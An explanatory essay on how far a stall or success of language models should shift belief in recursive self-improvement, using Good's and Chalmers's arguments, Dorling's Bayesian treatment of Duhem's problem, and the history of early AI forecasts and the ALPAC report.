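# How Much Evidence About One AI Paradigm Should Shift Beliefs About Recursive Self-Improvement

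## What recursive self-improvement claims, and what it leaves open about method

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Some researchers expect this loop to end in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid advance from machines about as capable as people to machines far more capable. Others expect it to speed up research somewhat and then stall. The idea dates from around 1960, long before the large language models that now dominate the field. Developers train these neural networks to predict text, then train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task.

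Because language models are the leading method, people tend to treat news about them as news about the intelligence explosion. If language models had stalled in 2025, someone who expected an intelligence explosion could have decided that it would never come, decided that it would come later by another route, or barely changed their view. The right response would have depended on what exactly that person believed, why the models had stalled, and how much other ways of building AI have in common with them.

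As of December 2026, no such stall has occurred. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models write most of the code inside the companies that build them and complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. People still direct most of the research. The question still matters, because the reasoning that determines how far a failure should lower someone's confidence must also determine how far a success should raise it.

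### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass the intellectual work of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the series would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument leaves open how anyone builds the first machine.

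Good had a view about method but kept it separate from his argument. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and to handle ordinary language with ease. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century, one of several dates he gave over the years. He declined to speculate about later machines because their designers would be ultraintelligent: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Whether his predictions were right has little bearing on the argument. He was wrong about the date. His prediction about method looks right in 2026, although nobody has yet built an ultraintelligent machine to confirm it.

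Good was too confident, though, when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that machines might do all of AI research and still not accelerate it, if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. In their models, acceleration sustains itself only when a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, with human labour and computing power held fixed.

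The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's reasoning apart into premises. Chalmers writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
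3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

Together, these premises imply that there will be superintelligence. Each assumes that no disaster, lack of will, deliberate prevention or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The timescales are generous, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments that AI will arrive. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Neither argument refers to an existing AI program, and Chalmers adds that the system need not be a computer. Someone who accepts these arguments has little reason to stop expecting AI, at least within centuries, when one technique disappoints. But Chalmers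 grants that AI's long record of failed optimism should make people revise their beliefs significantly.

The choice of paradigm matters at the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers supports that step by assuming that human-level AI will come from an "extendible method", meaning one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. The step follows from that definition, so the argument depends on whether the assumption is true. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which copies a brain neuron by neuron, may not be extendible either, because once the copy is accurate, a more accurate one is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible, because engineers can nearly always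 improve a program or a learning algorithm. He adds that if the first human-level AI came from a method that was not extendible, it would still help researchers find one that was.

Language models seem to pass because they are a form of machine learning, but a model that learns only by imitating human writing may share a limit with emulations: past some point, closer imitation may not produce anything superhuman. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers loosens that limit, because the model also learns from its own successes. It therefore matters at what level progress stalls. A stall well below human level would delay AI but leave open whether the method is extendible. If progress stalled right at human level, that would be evidence against the extension step, and the argument would have to rely on Chalmers's fallback.

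The last step, from AI+ to AI++, repeats Good's argument. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, although he thinks a more likely obstacle is that people or machines would choose not to proceed.

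### Three separate claims

These arguments combine beliefs that a person can hold separately. The arguments depend heavily on the *automation threshold*, the level at which AI can do AI research with little or no human help.

- The *feedback claim*: once AI passes the automation threshold, AI progress accelerates.
- The *arrival claim*: AI passes the automation threshold by a given date.
- The *abruptness claim*: the passage from modestly to vastly superhuman AI takes months or less, not years or decades.

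Common usage blurs feedback and abruptness. Chan and colleagues include both when they define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies "recursive self-improvement" far more broadly, even to loops in which humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls the much narrower sense used in 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term and meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Current models have no special insight into their own workings, and the research they automate consists largely of curating data and tuning training runs, as human researchers do. The narrow sense was therefore more closely tied than today's broad sense to one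 kind of machine, a program that can read and understand itself.

Chalmers leaned towards the feedback claim but did not claim early arrival. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he still thought an explosion worth taking very seriously. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, comes close to the reverse position in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential because parallel agents repeat one another's work and leading models keep getting more complex to build. He also expects the best human researchers to stay at work, so he does not make the full arrival claim. Someone could add that claim to his position without contradiction, since the condition Cunningham and colleagues derive can fail even with no humans in the loop.

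An abrupt jump does not require feedback either. Good considered it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human intellect could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running orders of magnitude faster, would plausibly amount to superintelligence even if every copy stayed at human level. In both cases the jump comes from money and hardware, without any machine having to design a better one.

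Feedback can also be slow. Ord stresses the "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes, and shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless this time shrinks towards zero. If each generation took three months, about as long as some large training runs now last, the 49 generations above would take about twelve years. At a week each, they would take less than a year.

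AI researchers divide along similar lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The agreement should count for somewhat less because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to accept.

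*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of acceleration at a stability boundary, where each gain in research ability adds more to future progress than the growing difficulty of research takes away. This boundary need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence, and acceleration could start before the threshold of full automation or still not have started after it.

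If model progress had stalled in 2025, that would have weakened claims of early arrival the most. Someone who held only the feedback claim could have kept it, unless the cause of the stall would also weaken the feedback loop, as a shortage of new research ideas would.

### Where one paradigm ends and another begins

A paradigm here is a broad approach to building AI, based on shared assumptions. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, popularised the word. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) summarises his account as saying that researchers treat awkward results as puzzles to solve within the paradigm, and lose confidence in it only when puzzles they cannot solve pile up.

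AI researchers draw the boundaries between paradigms in different places. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts three foundational paradigms: symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules; classical statistical learning; and deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks. Language models are only part of the third. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the methods as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017. The useful question is then how far back the common ancestor is between language models and whatever reaches human level. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of language models, thinks the first human-level systems may still come from deep learning. Gary Marcus, another sceptic, expects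 them to combine deep learning with something else.

| Where the boundary lies | What falls inside it | What a failure there would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Transformers that learn from text, with later fine-tuning | Other kinds of deep learning |
| Deep learning | Many-layered networks as engineers now train them | Hybrids, and networks closer to the brain's |
| Neural networks | All of the above except the non-network parts of hybrids | Programs that people write or evolve without networks |
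| All computation | Every possible program | Physical systems that do not compute, which Chalmers allows for |

Failures become less plausible further down the table. The human brain is itself a neural network, as Alexander notes, so if artificial networks failed, the likelier explanation would be that engineers had copied the wrong ones of the brain's features.

Whether a paradigm has failed can depend on where we draw its boundary. Genewein and colleagues class continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, as an evolution of the current paradigm because a large community already works on it with the most advanced models. Lambert, in Interconnects, lists it among the new categories of AI that need a paradigm shift. If language models stalled and continual learning then got them improving again, the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the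 old paradigm had failed.

For the same reason, evidence can be *paradigm-specific*, changing the odds for one way of building AI and leaving the others about where they were, or *paradigm-general*, changing the odds for every plausible way. Evidence usually falls in between. A shortage of human-written text would hurt language models badly and systems that learn by trial and error much less. A shortage of computing power would hurt nearly everything derived from deep learning. The broadest worry is that research itself gets harder. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, and a similar increase would affect even methods that nobody has invented yet.

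Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the advances that automated research could produce, so language models might find their own successor before they reach their limits. Lambert doubts this. He expects them to be excellent at improving known methods but worries that they will not find new ones. If Chan and colleagues are right, a stall would matter little if it came just after language models could automate AI research, but if it came just before, people would have to do most of the search for a successor.

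### What exactly falls short

A *shortfall* occurs when a paradigm does less by a stated date than its forecasters predicted. People use terms like this for disappointments in capability, adoption, revenue and share prices, but only capability bears directly on the three claims.

Adoption can lag while models improve. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and cultural adjustment among the causes. Revenue can disappoint for the same reasons, or because AI improves at the narrow skills of AI research but not at the broad range of tasks customers pay for, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues include in their models. Companies may also hold back their best research systems. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected developers to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for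 internal use. Sales could then be weak while companies rapidly automate their own research. Share prices are even less direct evidence of progress because they depend on what investors already expected. A company's shares can fall after its sales double if investors had expected sales to triple.

The AI boom of the early 1980s shows why the distinction matters. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that the excitement was mostly about commercially useful "expert systems", narrow programs for specialised tasks, rather than human-level AI. Poor sales of these programs were therefore weak evidence about human-level AI.

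Money affects AI capability after a delay. AI companies raise capital, buy computing power, use it to earn revenue and then raise more. If revenue or share prices fell far enough, they would buy fewer chips, and models would improve more slowly for a reason unrelated to the limits of the method. That would delay recursive self-improvement without making the feedback claim less plausible. But someone who saw only the slower progress would have trouble telling a shortage of money from a limit of the paradigm.

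## Dividing the blame for a failed prediction

Suppose someone forecasts an intelligence explosion by 2035 and it does not happen. The forecast depended on at least two beliefs: that language models would be able to do AI research by then, and that progress would accelerate once they could. At least one of these was wrong, but the failed forecast does not show which. Philosophers of science have worked on this kind of problem for more than a century.

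### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. To get a prediction from it, a physicist has to combine it with other assumptions, for example about how the measuring instruments work. Philosophers call these assumptions *auxiliary hypotheses*. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns only that the original hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false.

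One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light is a stream of particles. Together with assumptions about how materials attract and repel those particles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. The physicist François Arago thought such a result would refute the particle theory, but Duhem argued that the measurement refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, and that the false part could have been an assumption about how water acts on the particles. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer which organ is diseased from symptoms in the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

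Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis sometimes works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept the mechanics but gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated from the predictions, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the deviation remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. If language models stall, someone who says "the theory is right, but this was the wrong method" could be right, as the astronomers were about Uranus, or wrong, as they were about Mercury.

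The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) summarises Thomas Kuhn as concluding that scientists who keep an old paradigm are not irrational, because they can always explain away awkward results, and that those who move to a new one are not irrational either. On these arguments alone, a believer in recursive self-improvement and a sceptic could both go on as before after any shortfall, but probability theory gives a more definite answer.

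### Dorling's calculation

The philosopher Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that the blame can be calculated from how strongly someone held each belief beforehand and how well the rival theories explain what happened.

It uses Bayes's theorem, which is simplest to state in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. Evidence multiplies the odds by the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

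new odds of T = old odds of T × P(evidence if T is true) ÷ P(evidence if T is false)

Dorling's main case is the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and scientists counted it as a great triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer fitted the observations, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment. This looks like a double standard, since they gave the same data a lot of weight when it seemed to support the theory and hardly any when it conflicted with it.

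Dorling thinks the scientists were right. He gives Newton's theory, T, a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis, H, a probability of 0.6. H was that no effect, such as tidal friction, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the tides slow the Earth's rotation, the Moon appears to speed up when time is measured by that rotation. T and H together rule out the Moon's observed motion, so at least one of them is false.

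If H is false, some unknown disturbance could produce the observation equally well whether or not Newton was right. Dorling's result therefore depends on the case where H is true and Newton was wrong. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory could not explain the motion either, and those that predicted a speeding-up tended to make it far too large. Dorling estimates that only about 2 percent of the probability a scientist of the time gave to rival theories went to ones that would produce the right kind of effect.

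We can treat the observation as having probability 1 when H is false. (The true figure is smaller, because the measurement had to come out at a particular value, but the same factor applies in every case and cancels.) If Newton was right, the observation requires H to be false, which has probability 0.4. If Newton was wrong, the observation could also occur with H true, provided one of the few suitable rivals was right, which has probability 0.02. This raises the total to 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.412. The Bayes factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.412, or about 0.97, so Newton's odds fall from 9 to about 8.7, and the probability of the theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897. If H is true, the observation requires both that Newton was wrong (0.1) and that a suitable rival was right (0.02), which gives 0.002. The odds of H therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.003, and its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

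Write s for the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories able to explain the result without giving up H. Dorling's formula is then:

new odds of T = old odds of T ÷ (1 + s × odds of H)

Dorling shows that H takes the blame much more because of s than because it was less probable to begin with. If H starts at 0.99 and Newton's theory at 0.9, H still falls to 0.165, while Newton's theory falls only to 0.75. If Newton's theory starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9, Newton's theory ends at 0.56 and H at 0.067. The result does not depend on precise measurement, because the precision cancels out, so the method also works for rough, qualitative predictions.

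The theory does far worse when s is large. Dorling's example is Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as many plausible rival theories had predicted. Marx's followers could blame an auxiliary hypothesis, but the rivals' success meant that the result still seriously damaged his theory. When every rival predicts the result, s is 1, and the formula reduces to multiplying the odds of T by the probability that H is false.

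### An explosion that does not come

Let T be the feedback claim, that AI progress accelerates once AI passes the automation threshold. Let H be the claim that the current paradigm passes that threshold by a given date. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives T a probability of 0.5 and H a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. For simplicity, suppose also that any acceleration would be fast enough to produce an obvious explosion by that date, and ignore other ways of building AI for now.

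It helps to imagine 100 possible futures:

- In 30, both claims are true and there is an explosion.
- In 30, the paradigm passes the threshold but progress does not accelerate.
- In 20, progress would have accelerated but the paradigm never reaches the threshold.
- In 20, both claims are false.

If the date passes without an explosion, the first 30 futures drop out. The feedback claim is true in 20 of the remaining 70, so its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.29, while that of H falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Dorling's formula gives the same answer with s equal to 1, because everyone who rejected the feedback claim expected no explosion. The case is therefore closer to that of Marx's prediction than to that of the Moon. Someone who knows only that no explosion came should become a good deal less confident in the feedback claim.

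Suppose they then learn that H was false, because language models never became able to do AI research without a great deal of human help. That rules out another 30 futures, the ones in which AI passed the threshold and no explosion followed. The feedback claim is true in 20 of the remaining 40, so its probability returns to 0.5. It had fallen to 0.29 only because AI might have passed the threshold without any acceleration. With that possibility ruled out, the missing explosion is no evidence about feedback, because both sides expected no explosion from AI that could not do the research.

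The calculation so far assumes that T and H are independent, but they may have common causes. A shortage of good research ideas, for instance, would make both less likely. Suppose H has a probability of 0.7 if the feedback claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, which still averages to 0.6. The paradigm then falls short in 15 of the 50 futures in which the feedback claim is true and in 25 of the 50 in which it is false. Learning that it fell short lowers the probability of the feedback claim to 15 out of 40, or 0.375.

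That figure averages over different reasons for the failure, and learning the reason can matter as much as learning that the paradigm failed. Suppose the developers ran out of money in 10 of those 15 futures and in 10 of those 25, and ran out of ideas in the rest. The probability of the feedback claim then stays at 10 out of 20, or 0.5, if they ran out of money, but falls to 5 out of 20, or 0.25, if they ran out of ideas.

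The failure of the leading method bears directly on the arrival claim. Suppose again that T and H are independent, and that another method has a 0.15 chance of passing the threshold by the date if the current one does not. The chance that some method arrives in time is initially 0.6 plus 0.15 of the remaining 0.4, or 0.66. Since the feedback claim has a probability of 0.5, the chance of an explosion by the date is 0.33. If the current paradigm fails, the chance of arrival falls to 0.15 and the chance of an explosion by the date falls to 0.075. The forecast loses more than three-quarters of its probability, while the feedback claim stays at 0.5.

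The earlier account also needs a small correction because there is a 0.15 chance that another method could have arrived in time. Such a method could have caused an explosion, so the absence of an explosion is slight evidence against feedback even after the current paradigm has failed, and it lowers the feedback claim to 0.46. The claim returns to 0.5 only if we learn that no method passed the threshold. The failure of one method might also make the next less likely to succeed, which the fixed figure of 0.15 ignores.

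### Failure before the threshold and after it

If AI does pass the threshold and progress still does not accelerate, that would refute the feedback claim under the simple assumptions above. In practice some doubt would remain, because each round of improvement might take a long time, or a shortage of chips might hold the automated researchers back. Conversely, progress might speed up for an unrelated reason, such as a large increase in spending.

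Suppose that in the few years after AI passes the threshold, people would see a clear acceleration with probability 0.8 if the feedback claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The probability of the claim then falls from 0.5 to 0.18 if they see no acceleration and rises to 0.89 if they see one. The table compares these cases with the earlier ones. Its second row keeps the simple assumption that an acceleration would be unmistakable, and none of the rows covers other methods.

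| What someone learns | Feedback claim if T and H are independent | Feedback claim if T and H are linked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No explosion by the date, and nothing else | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| The paradigm did not pass the threshold | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| The paradigm passed the threshold, and it is too early to see the effect | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The paradigm passed the threshold, and progress did not visibly accelerate | 0.18 | 0.24 |
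| The paradigm passed the threshold, and progress visibly accelerated | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A believer can abuse this distinction by insisting after every disappointment that AI has not passed the threshold yet. Duhem discusses a similar case in physics, where the philosopher Édouard Le Roy had argued that no experiment could contradict the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. If a body's acceleration varied, physicists would conclude that it was not falling freely, because the law had become a definition of free fall. In the same way, if people decide that AI has passed the automation threshold only when they see progress accelerate, the feedback claim is true by definition and has no empirical content.

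To avoid this, people have to define the threshold before they know the outcome and without reference to acceleration, for example by the share of research work that AI completes without human help. Dorling makes the same demand of Freud's followers. They may blame repression when a patient's family denies what the theory predicted, but only if they can specify, without relying on Freud's theory, when repression should occur.

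The threshold is also unlikely to be sharp, so when the date arrives, AI may be doing much of the research but not nearly all of it. The failed forecast could even raise the probability of the feedback claim. Dorling describes cases in which a prediction fails but what happens instead is much easier to explain if the theory is true. In one, the Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism. The result differed from the prediction by a factor of two, but physicists still counted it as strong support because the effect would have been very surprising if the idea were false. Another example is Marx predicting an unlikely revolution and getting only the date wrong.

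Suppose there is no explosion by the date, but AI research has clearly sped up as AI took over more of the work. Say this outcome has a probability of 0.5 if the feedback claim (T) is true but the claim that the paradigm reaches the threshold (H) is false, and 0.1 if T is false. It cannot happen if both T and H are true, because there would have been a full explosion. If T starts at 0.5 and H at 0.6, independent of each other, the probability of the feedback claim rises to 0.67, even though the forecast was wrong. Dorling points out that some other result would have had to count against the theory. Here, the probability would have fallen to 0.18 if there had been neither an explosion nor a speed-up.

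### Objections to the calculation

Deborah Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, argues that calculations like Dorling's describe how someone might have divided the blame without showing that they divided it correctly. The result depends on the starting probabilities, and swapping those of Newton's theory and the auxiliary hypothesis shifts the blame to the theory. Mayo also doubts that anyone could justify giving Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for all other theories combined, including those nobody has thought of.

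Mayo also objects to the figure of 0.003 because it implies that astronomers had positive grounds for thinking the auxiliary hypothesis false. When a prediction fails, scientists may merely be unable to rule that out, and she thinks the Moon's motion on its own left astronomers in that position.

In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), Mayo argues that in practice scientists test the auxiliary hypothesis separately. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight, and one set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His belief in Einstein's theory did not sway his colleagues, and his argument depended on a detailed analysis of the data, which indicated that the mirror had distorted. Mayo calls this approach error statistics and says it separates the test of an auxiliary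 hypothesis from the judgement of the main theory. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* treats the availability of such separate evidence as perhaps the weakest point in Quine and Duhem's position.

Mayo is right that the figure of 0.29 in the AI example depends heavily on how confident the person was in the current paradigm. If they gave H a probability of 0.95, their probability for the feedback claim, T, would fall to 0.05, but if they gave H only 0.1, it would fall to 0.47. That range is too wide to be much use. But people can test H separately by giving AI systems real research work and recording how much human help they need. If the systems need a lot, everyone who considers T and H independent returns to a probability of 0.5 for T, however confident they had been in H.

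Her objection to the starting probabilities is also weaker here than for Newton's theory. It is hard to say what we should observe if Newton was wrong, because he could have been wrong in countless ways. If the feedback claim is wrong, AI passes the threshold and progress does not accelerate, whatever the reason. The same difficulty still affects the 0.15 chance that another method arrives in time, which has to cover methods nobody has invented, and the link between T and H. The fall to 0.375 depends on a judgement about how much the causes of reaching the threshold overlap with the causes of accelerating beyond it, and no single test can settle that.

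Michael Strevens is a Bayesian, but in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) he thinks the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who believes Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's calculation depends on a figure for how well Newton's rivals explain the Moon's motion, and someone who doubts that evidence can divide the blame will presumably doubt that figure too. Strevens's alternative omits the figure and counts only the effect of learning that the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis are not both true. With Dorling's starting probabilities, that would leave Newton's theory at 0.78 and the auxiliary hypothesis, H, at 0.13. H still takes most of the blame, but the split is much less lopsided than Dorling's.

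Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian confirmation and auxiliary hypotheses revisited*, reply that this simplification assumes far more than it appears to and oversimplifies the problem. In the Moon example, astronomers knew that one of two beliefs was false, but they also knew the direction and size of the discrepancy, which hardly any rival theory could match. That extra information kept the probability of Newton's theory at 0.897. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two solutions and also prefers Dorling's.

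In the simplest AI example, both methods give 0.29, because "no explosion by the date" means exactly that T and H are not both true. Real observers would know more, including how far the models got, whether research sped up at all and why progress stopped. The earlier examples show that such details can put the probability of the feedback claim anywhere from 0.18 to 0.67. Dorling's fuller calculation is the better guide because an update that ignores these details leaves out most of the evidence.

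One remaining worry is that a determined believer can always find another excuse. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly treat this resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, although one such excuse led to the discovery of Neptune. The Bayesian treatment allows excuses, but implausible ones count against the theory. According to *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), it assigns probability to a theory together with its auxiliary hypotheses, so adding an implausible hypothesis makes the combination less probable. The paper interprets the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between healthy and failing research programmes in the same way.

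In the worked example, the person can plausibly blame a missing explosion on language models, because they had already given a 0.4 chance to the models falling short. Other excuses are much less plausible. Suppose AI has clearly passed the threshold, nobody can see any acceleration, and a believer says that companies are hiding it. If the chance of successfully hiding an acceleration was 0.01 beforehand, the probability of the feedback claim falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, even after allowing for the possibility of hiding.

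### When the paradigm succeeds

Suppose instead that language models pass the threshold by the date, but it is too early to see whether progress accelerates. With the same figures, the arrival claim rises from 0.66 to 1, and the chance of an explosion rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If T and H are independent, the feedback claim stays at 0.5, as it did when the paradigm failed. If they are linked as above, it rises to 0.58.

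That rise is smaller than the fall to 0.375 because success was the more likely outcome. A 0.6 chance of ending at 0.58 and a 0.4 chance of ending at 0.375 average out to 0.5, the person's starting confidence. Bayes's theorem requires this average to equal the starting confidence, so no one who follows it can say that a stall in language models is no evidence either way about feedback and then take their success as proof of it. Someone whose confidence in the feedback claim would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 if the paradigm passed the threshold must let it fall to 0.05 if the paradigm fell short. No one with these starting figures could rise to 0.9, because even a fall to zero would not balance it. Likewise, sceptics who would treat a stall as strong evidence against feedback have to count success as evidence for it.

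As of December 2026, language models have beaten most forecasts, but people still direct most AI research. The models' progress is therefore evidence only that the current paradigm will pass the threshold. Suppose it raises the probability of H from 0.6 to 0.8. If T and H are independent, the chance of an explosion by the date rises from 0.33 to about 0.42, and the probability of the feedback claim stays the same. If T and H are linked, the probability of the feedback claim rises only from 0.5 to 0.54. Much larger increases would need evidence that research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

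## What the AI winters showed, and what people concluded

Language models have not stalled, so the closest precedents for a leading method falling short are the two "AI winters", when funding for AI and confidence in it fell after it failed to meet expectations. The first began around 1973, after failures in machine translation, neural networks and general problem-solving programs. The second began in the late 1980s, after a boom in programs that companies bought to do specialised work. Critics in both periods found real faults in the methods of the day, and many observers then assumed that methods nobody had properly tried would share those faults.

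### The early forecasts

Most early AI researchers wrote symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

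Muehlhauser, who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers have exaggerated some of it. Simon's often-quoted 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected people to keep their economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

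The most dramatic forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, and that it would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon have incalculable powers. That would be a forecast of both early arrival and abrupt takeoff, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it when he saw it in print. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspells the name of the robot it is about, and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter complained of imaginary quotations. Minsky may still have said something similar, but the quotation is too unreliable to count as a failed forecast of recursive self-improvement.

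I. J. Good published several forecasts with dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion at 1978. In 1965 he gave only "within the twentieth century", and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good revised his arrival claim, moving the date back by 16 years, but kept his feedback claim about what would follow. This was defensible because no machine had come anywhere near doing AI research.

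### Machine translation

The first large failure was in machine translation. For about a decade, three US government agencies paid for research on translating Russian scientific papers into English by computer. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM had produced tidy sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." In 1964 the agencies had an advisory committee set up to judge the results, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

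*Language and Machines*, the 1966 report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected versions cost more than ordinary human translation and took slightly longer. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics texts read 21 percent more slowly and had 29 percent lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

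The committee printed sample translations that show what was going wrong. In a list of plants from an article on space biology, two of the four systems failed to determine whether a Russian word meant "onion" or "bow". One of them translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". Human readers hardly notice such ambiguities because they know that a word listed between peas and pine trees is unlikely to mean a weapon. The programs had dictionaries and some grammar but very little knowledge of this kind.

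ALPAC also pointed out that the sentences from the 1954 demonstration were more readable than the output of systems ten years later, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, considers this comparison flawed because the 1954 system was built for a small set of sentences, while the later ones had to cope with any text. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but the demonstration had misled people for the same reason, because its small set of sentences avoided most of what makes translation hard.

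The committee did not call machine translation impossible. Its case against machine translation was partly economic, since the government already had more translators than it needed. Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computer research into language. He wanted large-scale work because experiments with miniature models of language had been misleading, and the real problems appeared only with big enough grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

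The public and other scientists drew a much broader conclusion from the report. According to Hutchins, they took it to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and for years an interest in the field was almost shameful. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose." Substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years. The report was not the only cause of the decline, since the Georgetown project had received no funding after 1963.

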